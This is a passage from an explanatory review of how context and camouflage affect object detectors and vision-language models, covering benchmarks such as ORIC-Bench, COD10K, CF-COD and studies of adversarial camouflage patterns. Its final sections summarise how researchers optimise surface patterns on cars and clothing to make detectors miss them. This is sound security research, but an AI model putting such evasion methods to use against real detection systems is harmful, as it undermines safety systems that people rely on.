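This steady decline differs from the *ContextShift* result, where detectors did best on backgrounds of intermediate fit. The two studies measure fit differently. The curves changed shape when Bersch and colleagues measured fit using distances from a dictionary-like database or from CLIP's text representations, so their result concerns visual resemblance between classes as much as meaning.

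They also examined which class each image patch suggested in one of the classifiers, ViT-B/16. Most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds came from images in which few patches suggested the right object. Errors in which many patches suggested the right object increased only modestly. In this model, an unrelated background mostly seems to weaken the evidence from the object before the model combines the patches into an answer.

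### Unexpected objects in ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues, who reported GPT-5's errors with the train and the sports ball, used 1,000 unaltered COCO photographs. Their collection, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 yes-or-no questions, half about objects that are present but unexpected and half about objects that are absent but expected.

To find unexpected objects, they measured the total area each class covered in a photograph and split the classes at the median. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger classes, without the picture, and asked whether one of the smaller classes was likely to be there. If GPT-5 answered no, they could use that object in a question. For example, a banana in a photograph would qualify if GPT-5 was told only that the photograph contained a laptop and a chair, and predicted that it did not contain a banana.

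To choose the absent objects, they used CLIP to find the photograph most similar to the original. They then scored how well a phrase such as "an image contains oven" matched that second photograph, and chose the highest-scoring absent classes. In one example, an oven scored 57, a microwave 22 and a spoon 16.

A pilot test with 50 questions produced a striking result. Li and colleagues started with questions from POPE, an older test of whether models invent objects in COCO photographs. They kept each photograph and its correct answer but changed the object. A question about a baseball bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle, and a question about a truck in a rural scene became one about a sheep, although the only animal was a cow. GPT-5's F1 fell from 100 to 61, and three other models fell from between 96 and 98 to about 58. (This F1 is the average of separate scores for "yes" and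 "no", so random guessing gives about 50.)

Li and colleagues argued that visual difficulty could not explain the drop because the photographs were the same. But the objects were different, and a distant vehicle can be much harder to see than a bat in a player's hands. A cow also looks more like a sheep than like a truck. With only 50 questions, a score of 60 has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so the pilot does not reliably estimate the size of the effect.

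The full test gave higher scores. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025.

| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on ORIC-Bench | Present objects found | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.03 | 79.55 | 74.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 88.56 | 78.61 | 70.9% | 13.4% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.68 | 76.87 | 71.6% | 17.7% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 84.99 | 72.48 | 91.7% | 44.9% |
| OWLv2 | 86.53 | 72.02 | 63.1% | 18.6% |
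| Emu3-Chat | 86.66 | 64.78 | 49.2% | 17.6% |

(GPT-5's 13.4% comes from its overall share of "yes" answers, because the paper's printed figure for absent objects conflicts with its other results.)

Six models scored within four points of one another on POPE but were spread across 15 points on ORIC-Bench. A fairly small model, with about 8 billion parameters, scored best, although the test doesn't compare different sizes of the same model.

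Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro found far more of the unexpected objects than the other models did, but it also reported nearly half of the absent objects as present. This partly reflects the confidence threshold of 0.25, which Li and colleagues chose after trying several values on OWLv2. Context still mattered at that threshold. The detector correctly rejected 85.5% of absent objects when the researchers picked them at random, but only 53.1% when they picked objects expected in the scene.

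GPT-5 helped choose the questions, and its own guesses about what belongs in a scene determined which objects counted as unexpected. There is little sign that this put it at a disadvantage. GPT-5's recall fell by 9.6 points when randomly chosen present objects were replaced with ones it had selected, compared with 12.1 points for InternVL3 and 18.5 for Emu3.

Li and colleagues also examined questions that the three best models got wrong in all four wordings. They concluded that expectations based on the whole scene, such as an office, mislead the models more than expectations based on particular accompanying objects. They attributed 71 of 150 classified errors (47%) to scene expectations. But scene questions also made up 49% of a sample of the test questions, so scene errors may be the most common simply because the test has more scene questions.

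### Whether the unexpected objects are just smaller

Li and colleagues took the unexpected objects from the smaller classes in each photograph, and small objects are harder to recognise in any setting. The table shows how the two tests differ and how often GPT-5 found an object that was present.

| Object size | Share of POPE | Share of ORIC-Bench | Found in POPE | Found in ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
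| Small | 27.6% | 44.8% | 78.2% | 67.9% |
| Medium | 34.9% | 41.2% | 88.5% | 71.7% |
| Large | 37.4% | 14.0% | 94.3% | 84.3% |

GPT-5 found fewer objects in ORIC-Bench at every size, so the mix of sizes can't be the whole explanation. Its contribution can be estimated by applying ORIC-Bench's mix to GPT-5's results on POPE:

0.448 × 78.2% + 0.412 × 88.5% + 0.140 × 94.3% = 84.7%

The figure is 87.7% with POPE's own mix, and the ORIC-Bench results average 71.7%, a gap of 16 points. Size therefore accounts for about 3 of those 16 points. The same calculation gives about 3 of 14 points for Qwen3-VL and 3 of 18 for InternVL3.

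The true share could be larger because the size groups are broad. The medium group runs from 24 to 96 pixels on a side, a sixteenfold range in area, and ORIC-Bench's objects may be near the bottom of that range. The unexpected objects could also be more blurred or more often partly hidden. A better comparison would match the objects GPT-5 guessed were absent with equally small objects it guessed were present.

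The questions about absent objects avoid this problem, since an absent object has no size. Asking about expected objects instead of random ones made GPT-5 wrongly answer "yes" 11.7 percentage points more often and Qwen3-VL 13.3 points more often. The same effect could appear if the expected objects were present but unlabeled, but a manual check of 150 such questions found only three faulty ones. These questions are the stronger half of the ORIC evidence, although some of the errors may come from confusing similar things, like the cow and the sheep.

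### Tests from 2026

GPT-5's scores from August 2025 don't describe the models of late 2026, and more recent tests measure somewhat different abilities. In *What Remains OOD?* (October 2026), Luo, Yang and colleagues tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts and found that later models were not always better. Their test measures which concepts a model recognises, regardless of which other objects appear with them. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026) uses images that contradict common sense. Most models correctly answered only about 30% of its questions about objects' colours.

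In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (April 2026) ran the test closest in design to ORIC. They generated 124 everyday scenes, each with one out-of-place object, and erased one object that belonged there. They asked about both objects, first neutrally and then after increasingly confident false hints, such as "I am certain there is no object in the image."

Larger models were not consistently better at resisting the hints. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, scored higher than the 7-billion version at recognising the odd object in close-up crops (78.3 against 67.9) but lower at resisting false hints (14.0 against 21.8 out of 100). These hints came from the user's words, so the second score measures deference to the user more than learned associations between objects.

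## What goes wrong when objects are camouflaged?

Unlike a train in an office, a camouflaged object is often where one would expect it but hard to see. For a moth on a tree trunk, the setting favours the moth in the earlier odds calculation, but the local evidence is close to 1 to 1 because the moth's own pixels give little sign of it. A detector may then miss the moth. It is also common for a model trained to find hidden animals to report one in a scene that has none.

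### How camouflage works

Most camouflage relies on two principles. In background matching, an object has the same colours, brightness and texture as its surroundings, like a white hare on snow. In disruptive colouring, strong markings break up the outline, so that parts of the object look like separate things. A tiger's stripes, for example, can pass for grass and shadow. Many animals combine the two. *SeamCam* (2026) describes the shared result as an animal that does not stand out as a separate object. (A pattern optimised to fool a detector is different, because people may see it easily.)

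Background matching removes the differences in colour and texture that normally separate an object from what is behind it. Disruptive colouring weakens an animal's edges, and the sharpest boundaries may run across its body instead of around it, so a detector may box only the head or merge the animal with the surrounding leaves. The remaining cues are overall shape, small details such as an eye and, in video, movement. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Camouflaged Object Detection and Beyond* that early methods used hand-designed measures of texture, colour and brightness, and worked only in simple scenes with uniform backgrounds.

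How hard a camouflaged object is to find depends mostly on its contrast with its immediate surroundings. A brown lizard on a brown branch is hard to find even if the rest of the picture is green. In *CAMotion*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 474 videos of camouflaged animals from 151 species. In most frames, the animal's colours differed very little from those right next to it, while its contrast with the whole image varied widely.

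### Camouflaged object detection as a task

Camouflaged object detection (COD) is a separate research field with its own models and test sets. Despite the name, most of its models produce a mask that marks every pixel of the hidden object instead of drawing a box around it, and they don't classify the object.

The best-known collection, COD10K, dates from 2020 and has 10,000 images. Of these, 5,066 contain camouflaged objects, mostly animals. Researchers use 3,040 of those for training and 2,026 for testing. Of the other images, 1,934 show only background and 3,000 show objects that are not camouflaged. Other common test sets are CAMO, CHAMELEON and NC4K.

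Researchers usually report four scores, which Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026) define in *CFCamo*:

- mean absolute error, the average difference per pixel between the predicted mask and the correct one
- the weighted F-measure, which combines precision and recall over pixels and gives more weight to errors that people would notice
- the S-measure, which compares the structure of the two masks
- the E-measure, which combines pixel-by-pixel agreement with agreement over the whole image

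A model that finds nothing can score misleadingly well on two of these metrics. If an animal covers 2% of an image, an empty mask is correct for the other 98%, so its mean absolute error is only 0.02. Its S-measure is about 0.5, but its IoU, calculated here from masks instead of boxes, is zero.

Specialist models are designed for hidden objects. SINet first searches for likely regions and then identifies the object within them, ZoomNet processes each image at three scales, and many others learn to predict the object's boundary as an extra task. A general detector has to recognise many classes in everyday photographs, where most objects are reasonably visible. But the specialists usually train only on images that contain a camouflaged object, so they don't learn to report that there isn't one.

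### Finding an object and accepting its description

A general model may miss a hidden animal because it can't separate the animal from the background, or because it finds the animal but doesn't match it to the words in the prompt. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) tested these two explanations on SAM 3, a segmentation model that outlines everything matching a short phrase. Gairola and colleagues used the same model to outline objects in their generated scenes.

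SAM 3 multiplies two numbers to score each possible object:

final score = match with the phrase × presence score for the whole image

The presence score estimates whether the image contains the target object. SAM 3 keeps an object only if its final score is at least 0.5. If a hidden owl has a match score of 0.9 but the presence score is 0.1, the final score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so SAM 3 leaves the owl out of its output.

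SAM 3 also maps the pixels that fit the phrase. Wu and colleagues read this map before the presence score could suppress it. The table shows the results on the COD10K test images.

| Phrase | Images with a detection | Overlap (IoU) of the map with the animal |
|---|---|---|
| "camouflaged object" | 2% | 0.473 |
| "camouflaged animal" | 6% | 0.767 |
| Class name of the animal | 67% | 0.797 |

When prompted with "camouflaged animal", SAM 3 located the animals almost as accurately as it did with their class names, but it reported a detection only about a tenth as often. Most of those misses were therefore failures to match the prompt to the animal. When Wu and colleagues fixed the presence score at 1 and changed nothing else, the IoU for "camouflaged object" rose from 0.010 to 0.469. The S-measure, which favours empty masks, fell slightly, from 0.503 to 0.483.

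The 2% figure is weak evidence of how camouflage affects SAM 3, because the model also accepted "salient object" in only 2% of the images in DUTS-TE, a collection of photographs whose main object stands out clearly. SAM 3 seems to reject phrases that describe how an object relates to its surroundings, whether or not the object is easy to see.

The class names give a fairer test, but even with them, SAM 3 detected nothing in a third of the images. Its median acceptance rate for ordinary categories in other collections was 99%. Camouflage probably explains much of the difference, although some of the animals may also have less familiar names. Someone searching for a hidden animal often doesn't know its name in advance.

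SAM 3 Agent first passes the user's phrase to a vision-language model, which tends to replace it with the name of an object before prompting SAM 3. SAM 3 Agent reached an S-measure of 0.806 on COD10K, compared with 0.503 for SAM 3 alone.

### Shapes made of coloured dots

Vision-language models do much worse when colour is the only cue. In *ChromouVQA*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) adapted colour-blindness test plates, in which a figure made of dots of one colour sits among dots of another. They generated 70,200 images from 17,100 black-and-white silhouettes, varying the colours and sometimes replacing the dots with polygons, crosses or stars.

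The questions covered nine tasks. In the recognition task, the model had to read text or a three-digit number, or name one of 134 animal shapes. In the size task, it had to identify which quarter of the image contained the largest shape, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Ten people answered the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Plain silhouettes | Recognition | Largest shape | All nine camouflaged tasks |
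|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 89.7 | 100 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 19.0 | 53.9 | 20.4 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 56.8 | 6.9 | 68.7 | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 1.7 | 59.3 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4 | 0.1 | 26.3 | 6.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 could name most of the plain silhouettes but almost none of the camouflaged ones, so a lack of vocabulary can't be the main problem. It picked the quarter with the largest shape at more than twice the chance rate, so it had not missed the figures completely. It apparently registered a difference in colour without seeing a recognisable outline. Some of the size answers may have come from judging which quarter had the most of one colour, which doesn't require seeing a shape.

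The images do contain enough information for a model to use. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL on 10,800 pairs of silhouettes and their camouflaged versions, its overall score rose from 18.6% to 60.6%. All the models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the best models of late 2026. The dot images are also a narrow kind of camouflage. A moth on bark matches its background in both texture and colour, but it has legs, shadows and depth, which the dots lack.

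### When the animal moves

Movement often reveals a camouflaged animal, and in 93.4% of the CAMotion videos the animal travels or changes its pose. Yao and colleagues compared 20 methods on 115 test videos. HGINet was the most accurate by most measures, although it analyses each frame separately and does not use movement. Its average IoU was 0.551, compared with 0.523 for ZoomNeXt, the best method designed for video.

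ZoomNeXt did better on an older and smaller video test (0.422 against 0.357), so movement isn't necessarily useless. But a video method can carry a mistake forward. If ZoomNeXt mistakes a patch of background for the animal, it tends to keep marking that patch in later frames. Its average IoU was 0.591 on videos of up to 200 frames and 0.430 on those of more than 400. HGINet could instead lose an animal that it had marked clearly a few frames earlier.

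Movement is also hard to measure in some scenes. Software can estimate how each pixel moves between frames, which sometimes reveals part of the animal's outline, but this helps little when the camera is also moving or the animal barely moves. The best methods struggled most with videos that had small or partly hidden animals, several animals at once, or edges that blended into the background, and less with motion blur.

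SAM 2, an earlier model in the same series as SAM 3, had an average IoU of 0.003, mostly because of the test's design. SAM 2 follows an object that the user marks in the first frame, but Yao and colleagues removed that mark so that all the methods had the same information. The score shows that SAM 2 doesn't search for hidden animals unprompted, but it doesn't measure how well SAM 2 follows an animal that somebody has marked.

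### Generating camouflaged scenes

Photographs of well-hidden animals are rare, and labelling them is slow. An annotator took between 3 and 20 minutes to label each CAMotion frame, and more than 60% of the outlines failed the initial check. Generated scenes could provide more images with known outlines.

Older methods of generating camouflage images usually keep a background and repaint the object to match it, which can produce an implausible picture, such as a tiger's face in a mountainside. Others keep the object and paint a matching background around it, but the scene may make no sense even if the colours fit. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *Text-guided Controllable Diffusion for Realistic Camouflage Images Generation* by using text to describe a plausible habitat.

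Their method has three main steps:

1. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, describes each of 4,040 real camouflage photographs. A faint coloured line around the animal helps the model find it, and the instructions forbid any mention of the line. If the object in a picture is conspicuous, the model imagines a setting that would hide it.
2. The researchers fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the photographs and descriptions. A small additional network reads the animal's mask and controls the position and shape of the generated animal.
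3. Another component adjusts the fine texture, which diffusion models often blur.

Qian and colleagues compared the images with real camouflage photographs using FID, a measure of how closely two collections of images resemble each other (lower is better). Their method scored 52.9 overall, compared with 64.3 for LAKE-RED, an earlier method that paints backgrounds around objects. For objects taken from camouflage photographs, their method had a negligible advantage over a general background generator, scoring 30.6 compared with 30.9.

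FID measures realism, and a realistic picture may still leave the animal in plain view. *SeamCam* scores how visible the animal is, and this score can be used to train an inpainting model to hide the animal better. It also provides 1,521 test images in which the animal starts out fully visible. In many existing collections the animal is already partly camouflaged or cropped, so a generator can appear successful without having hidden anything.

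### Conspicuous objects marked as camouflaged

A model trained to detect camouflaged objects should mark a hidden lizard and ignore a bright butterfly beside it. *CamDiff* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do this by adding a conspicuous object to existing camouflage photographs.

They divided each photograph into nine regions, one of which contained the hidden animal, and picked one of the other eight at random. They used a diffusion model to inpaint a new object there from a prompt such as "butterfly". They then used CLIP to check whether the result matched the prompt, and regenerated the object if it didn't. The hidden animal's pixels never changed, so its original mask remained correct.

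The method worked for 5,395 of 6,473 test images. In a small user study, people looking for the named object circled the new version first 98% of the time, so it was easier to see than the original. The table gives each model's F-measure on COD10K before and after the change.

| Model | Original images | With a conspicuous object |
|---|---|---|
| SINet | 0.708 | 0.620 |
| PFNet | 0.747 | 0.644 |
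| C2FNet | 0.764 | 0.656 |
| ZoomNet | 0.799 | 0.585 |

ZoomNet performed best of the four models on the original images and worst on the altered ones. Its result is the least certain, because it normally uses larger images than the generator could produce. The F-measure doesn't show whether the models detected the new object in addition to the hidden animal or instead of it.

Luo and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to separate any object from its background rather than what makes an object camouflaged. The training data would naturally lead to this. If the only object in every training image is camouflaged, "mark the object" and "mark the camouflaged object" produce the same masks, so training does not favour the second rule.

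Newer evidence supports this explanation. In 2026, Wu and colleagues trained a modified version of SAM 3, called UNVEIL, to report when a concept is absent. It wrongly accepted "camouflaged object" in only 2.6% of COD10K's empty background images, but in 79% of the DUTS-TE photographs, which show conspicuous objects. UNVEIL had learned to recognise empty scenes much better than to distinguish hidden objects from obvious ones.

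Part of the problem is that there is no agreed boundary between camouflaged and conspicuous objects. The same butterfly may be camouflaged on one leaf and conspicuous on another. UNVEIL made far fewer of these errors when Wu and colleagues asked it about salient and camouflaged objects together, so that it had to divide the scene between them.

### Reporting an animal that is not there

COD10K includes nearly 5,000 images without a camouflaged object, but researchers normally leave them out of training and testing. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined the consequences in *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* They built OPC16K, a dataset of 16,245 images. Its test set has 5,210 images of camouflaged objects, 2,000 of objects that are not camouflaged and 1,000 of empty backgrounds.

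The types of animal were matched across the collection as closely as possible. Spiders and insects are common in camouflage photographs, so without this step a model could have learned to label every spider as camouflaged and every sheep as not camouflaged. The table shows how often three existing methods marked something as camouflaged when nothing was.

| Method | Empty backgrounds | Visible objects | Average of the two |
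|---|---|---|---|
| CamoDiffusion | 95.3% | 100% | 97.7% |
| RUN | 94.8% | 100% | 97.4% |
| USCNet | 20.2% | 78.4% | 49.3% |

The average gives the two groups equal weight, although there are twice as many images of visible objects. If every image counts equally, USCNet's rate is (202 + 1,568) / 3,000, or 59%.

The two columns show different errors. On an empty background, the method has reported an object that isn't there. In a picture of a plainly visible sheep, it may have outlined the sheep correctly and only been wrong to treat it as camouflaged, the same error as with CamDiff. USCNet, which was designed to tell conspicuous and camouflaged objects apart, did much better on empty scenes but still marked most of the visible objects.

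The figures near 95% for empty backgrounds may also overstate the problem. Chen and colleagues turned each mask into a yes-or-no answer by counting an image as empty only if the method marked no pixels, so a few stray pixels count the same as a large, falsely detected animal. Requiring a minimum mask area would show how many of the errors would matter to a user.

Retraining can reduce these methods' errors. After Chen and colleagues retrained RUN on images that included empty scenes and visible objects, its error rate fell from 94.8% to 7.6% on empty backgrounds and from 100% to 21.8% on visible objects.

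### Testing the same scene with and without the animal

Empty photographs differ from camouflage photographs in many ways, such as location and lighting. To remove most of those differences, Li and colleagues built CF-COD, a set of 2,352 image pairs. Each pair has a test photograph from COD10K, CAMO or CHAMELEON and a counterfactual copy in which the inpainting tool ObjectClear has replaced the animal with background.

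A model gets credit for a pair only if it draws a box on the original and reports no camouflaged object in the copy:

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

Averaging the two rates would be misleading. A model that always draws a box is right on every original and wrong on every copy, so its average is 50% but its pair accuracy is zero. A model that never draws a box also has a pair accuracy of zero.

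The table gives the COD10K results in per cent. Seg-R1-7B is a vision-language model trained to find camouflaged objects. Qwen3-VL-4B is a general-purpose vision-language model, and CFCamo is a version of it that Li and colleagues trained on pairs of this kind.

| Model | Box on the original | No object reported in the copy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-R1-7B | 81.2 | 62.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.9 | 88.7 | 64.6 |
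| CFCamo | 92.3 | 95.3 | 87.7 |

Seg-R1-7B drew a box on 38% of the copies, even though the prompt allowed it to report no object. The general model missed more of the animals but made far fewer false detections, and its pair accuracy was higher.

Pair accuracy measures whether a model's decision changes when the animal disappears, regardless of where the model draws the box. A model that boxes a leaf in the original image and nothing in the copy without the animal gets full credit, so measuring whether the model found the animal requires a separate score.

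The standard COD10K test has an animal in every image, so it can't measure false detections in empty scenes. Suppose a wildlife camera takes 1,000 photographs, of which 20 contain a hidden animal. At the rates in the table, Seg-R1-7B would draw boxes on about 16 of those 20 and about 371 of the other 980. Only about 4% of the photographs it flagged would contain an animal.

This failure doesn't show up in the usual scores. When Li and colleagues trained a version of their model without the emptied scenes, it drew a box on nearly every copy, but its standard scores were almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues' results show the same problem in other models. The second column below is the average share of absent things that a model correctly rejected, across camouflaged objects, salient objects and ordinary categories.

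| Model | S-measure on COD10K | Absent things rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.503 | 99.6% |
| SAM 3, presence score fixed at 1 | 0.483 | 22.4% |
| Sa2VA-8B | 0.759 | 14.2% |
| SAM 3 Agent | 0.806 | 60.3% |
| ConceptSeg-R1 | 0.895 | 0.0% |

ConceptSeg-R1 had the best COD10K score in this group, but it never reported that an object was absent. SAM 3 missed many hidden animals because it scored them as absent. Fixing its presence score at 1 recovers many of these animals, but the model then also reports most objects that aren't there.

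### Whether inpainting affects the result

Erasing an animal can leave traces, such as a blurred patch, a change in texture or part of a leg that the original mask missed. A model trained to detect slight irregularities might mark the inpainted area, in which case the 38% would partly measure the quality of the inpainting.

The published rates allow a rough check of whether the edit itself prompts detections. Seg-R1-7B drew no box on 18.8% of the originals and reported no object in 62.1% of the copies with the animal removed. In 48.5% of pairs, it boxed the original and reported no object in the copy. In another 13.6%, it drew no box on the original and reported no object in the copy. That leaves 18.8 − 13.6 = 5.2% of pairs, or about 105, in which it drew no box on the original but did not report an empty scene in the copy. Some of these may be badly formatted answers. In the rest, the edit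 must have prompted the box, because nothing else in the image had changed.

In another 32.7% of pairs, the model drew a box on both images. This could be due to traces, something in the background or a tendency to always draw a box. A box on the repaired patch would suggest traces, while a box elsewhere in the repaired image would point to the background or the tendency. Grounding DINO drew no boxes on such repairs in Mütze and colleagues' street scenes, but it is a different detector, and those repairs were to plain road.

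Traces of inpainting could also make a model look better than it is. ObjectClear produced the emptied scenes for both CFCamo's training and its test, so CFCamo may have learned that signs of ObjectClear's repairs mean "no animal". Its 95.3% would then overstate how well it does on real empty scenes. Li and colleagues left the effect of inpainting quality for future work.

Two further tests would largely settle whether the models respond to the animal's removal or to the inpainting. One would use ObjectClear to inpaint an equally large patch of background while leaving the animal in place. If CFCamo then stopped detecting the animal, it would be responding to the inpainting. The other would run the same models on COD10K's 1,934 real background images, which have not been inpainted.

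OPC16K's empty scenes are ordinary photographs with no inpainting, and the specialist methods made false detections on them too. But those methods are different models from Seg-R1-7B, and a single marked pixel counted as an error, so the results can't be used to estimate how much of Seg-R1-7B's 38% would remain on unedited scenes.

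## How does a pattern designed against a detector differ from ordinary camouflage?

Ordinary camouflage makes an object look more like its background. Adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern that a program has optimised to make a detector fail. It exploits what the detector has learned about the object, so it can work even when people can easily see the object.

In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared patterns designed against a detector with ordinary camouflage on simulated people. They built AttackScenes, a set of 20 virtual places, such as a bathroom and a market, each with 18 cameras and three levels of light, giving 1,080 images for each outfit and pose. The table shows the percentage of images in which Faster R-CNN recognised the person with a confidence of at least 0.5.

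| Outfit | Standing | Walking | Sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| Army camouflage clothing, cap and goggles | 97 | 94 | 94 |
| Natural pictures on the clothing | 96 | 93 | 95 |
| Three optimised patterns | 39 | 26 | 70 |
| Eight optimised patterns | 7 | 4 | 46 |

Army clothing made almost no difference, but this did not fairly test background matching, because the same outfit appeared in every scene and would have stood out in a bathroom. The natural pictures are a more useful comparison because they also made the clothing look unusual, yet the detector still found nearly everyone. The large drop in detection must therefore come from the optimisation. The optimised patterns worked less well on sitting people, whose pose hid some of them.

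The effect also depended on the detector. Huang and colleagues optimised the eight patterns against one version of Faster R-CNN, which then found only 4% of the walking people. A version with a different backbone found 78%, YOLOv3 found 69% and RetinaNet found 72%. If the patterns had only made people harder to see, detection rates should have fallen about equally for all the detectors. Much of the effect therefore came from features particular to one network, although every detector missed some people.

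### Optimising a pattern over many views

A pixel attack has to work on only one image, while a pattern on a car has to work from many directions and in changing light. Researchers therefore put the pattern on a 3D model, render it in many simulated scenes, and adjust the pattern to lower the detector's average confidence:

minimise the average of F(object with pattern T, viewpoint v, scene s) over all v and s

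F is the detector's confidence that the object is there. Suppose one pattern lowers F to 0.1 when the object is viewed from the front but leaves it at 0.9 from the side, while another pattern gives 0.3 from both angles. The second pattern is better because its average F is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the first.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes testing patterns on a simulated car from 1,440 directions, with eight vertical angles at every 2 degrees around the car.

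A pattern that works in simulation may still fail on a real vehicle. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons. Renderers that supply gradients usually simplify light and reflections, so the pattern looks different in a photograph. A flat pattern also stretches or shrinks when wrapped around curved bodywork. The paper's method, tested on a model car, is designed to correct both problems.

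### From simulation to real objects

Many physical tests use toy-sized cars. *R-PGA* (2026) used printed stickers on a 1:24 model Audi about 20 centimetres long, and the gradient-calibration study also used 1:24 models. These tests include real printing, light and cameras, but they don't reproduce the dirt, large reflective surfaces or viewing distances of a street.

In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised a pattern against four detectors and tested it on a 1:18 model car. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 50%. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a full-size Audi. The models they attacked combine images from six cameras into an overhead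 map of the surroundings and locate vehicles on it.

| Study | Result in simulation | Physical object | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Detector found 7% of standing people | Volunteers | Detector found 17% of standing people |
| Huang and colleagues | Not reported for cars | Two full-size cars | Detector found the car in 29 of 120 photographs (24%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 77% to 82% of attacks succeeded | 1:18 model car | 66% to 73% succeeded |
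| Lyu and colleagues | AP fell from 61.8 to 19.1 | Full-size Audi | Models lost 42% to 64% of their earlier detections |

In the model-car test, the clearest measure of the gap, success was 9 to 11 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated scenes and the places where they took the photographs.

The detector found a higher share of standing volunteers than of standing people in simulation, but a lower share of sitting volunteers (22%, compared with 46% in simulation). In video of volunteers walking and changing pose, it found the person in 865 of 3,693 frames, or 23%. The patterns worked less well in the dark, at steep angles, at a distance and when movement blurred them. Huang and colleagues photographed the two cars from only 8 to 12 metres away and within 45 degrees to either side, so the 24% is weak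 evidence of how well the pattern would work on a car seen from further away.

Lyu and colleagues measured their two results differently, so the results don't show how much of the effect remained on the real car. Before the simulated test, the researchers trained the models further on 500 simulated samples, because the models had learned from real photographs and did poorly on simulated images.

The physical test used 150 recorded samples of the Audi in normal paint, 150 with the new pattern and 150 with a pattern from an earlier method. The earlier pattern reduced the models' detections by 29% to 43%. The car was not recorded in an unoptimised bold pattern, so some of the lost detections may come from covering a car in unusual colours, or from differences between the recordings.

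Further training on 500 simulated samples with the camouflaged car raised the main model's AP from 19.1 to 61.5. A smaller model, which had scored 72.1 on the normal car, recovered less, from 28.5 to 47.9. The training and test images had the same pattern, so the recovery doesn't show that either model would resist a new one.

### Fooling people as well as detectors

A pattern optimised to fool a detector can be conspicuous, which makes it poor camouflage if people are also looking. In *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) tried to fool both people and detectors. They first coloured a simulated person to match a particular landscape, then adjusted the pattern to defeat YOLOv3 while keeping the colours close to the first version. The table shows how often YOLOv3 found the person, with the average squared pixel difference from the background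 in brackets.

| | Winter valley | Forest | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 100% (858) | 100% (729) | 100% (1,377) |
| Matched to the background | 73% (252) | 69% (169) | 30% (118) |
| Matched, then optimised | 25% (327) | 24% (299) | 10% (525) |

Background matching alone hid the person from the detector in 70% of the desert images, so ordinary camouflage can defeat a detector when it suits the scene. The army clothing in AttackScenes generally did not suit its scenes. Optimising the pattern against the detector hid the person more often but made the pattern match the background less well, especially in the desert.

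Sun and colleagues used the pixel difference as a substitute for human viewers, but it is a weak one because a person can have nearly the same average colour as the sand and still have an obvious outline. The test used only rendered images. The final pattern was also less effective against Faster R-CNN, a detector it was not designed for, which still found 51% to 77% of the people.

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to repaint vehicles in real photographs from COCO and an aerial collection. They matched each vehicle either to its immediate surroundings or to something typical of the scene, such as water for a boat on a lake. On COCO, matching the surroundings lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by about 18 points, from 85.6 to 67.2. Also training the diffusion model to defeat the detector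 lowered AP by about another 52 points, to 15.0.

The people in the study judged only how well the styles matched. They chose which of three edited vehicles best matched the surroundings or a reference object, and preferred Fang and colleagues' version to those of two earlier methods in 53% of comparisons using the surroundings and 85% using a reference object. Timing people as they searched for the vehicle would show whether the camouflage hid it.

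Fang and colleagues also projected the edited pictures onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and photographed them. They reported a 100% success rate, but they tested only 15 images and used unusually high confidence thresholds of 0.806 for COCO and 0.948 for the aerial pictures, so a vehicle that scored 0.7 counted as missed. They give only upper limits for the scores, 0.71 in one group and 0.55 in another, so the detector might have found some of the vehicles at a threshold of 0.5.

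A pattern that fools one detector may be easy for another to find. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten pasted ten published adversarial patches onto satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches. The detector scored an F1 of 0.999 on 1,029 test images, which led him to question whether such patches count as camouflage. However, it had trained on the same ten patches, so it might not recognise a new design.

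### A pattern that affects other cars

A pattern on one car can slightly change how well a detector finds the cars around it. In *CCA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) painted a simulated Toyota with a pattern optimised to lower the detector's scores for the unpainted cars nearby. They tested it at 18 new places in a simulated city centre, from 20 camera directions at each. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector's box overlapped an unpainted car with an IoU above 0.5.

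| Detector | Toyota in plain colours | Random patterns | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 60.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 48.2 | 47.9 | 46.7 |
| FCOS | 46.3 | 46.4 | 45.4 |

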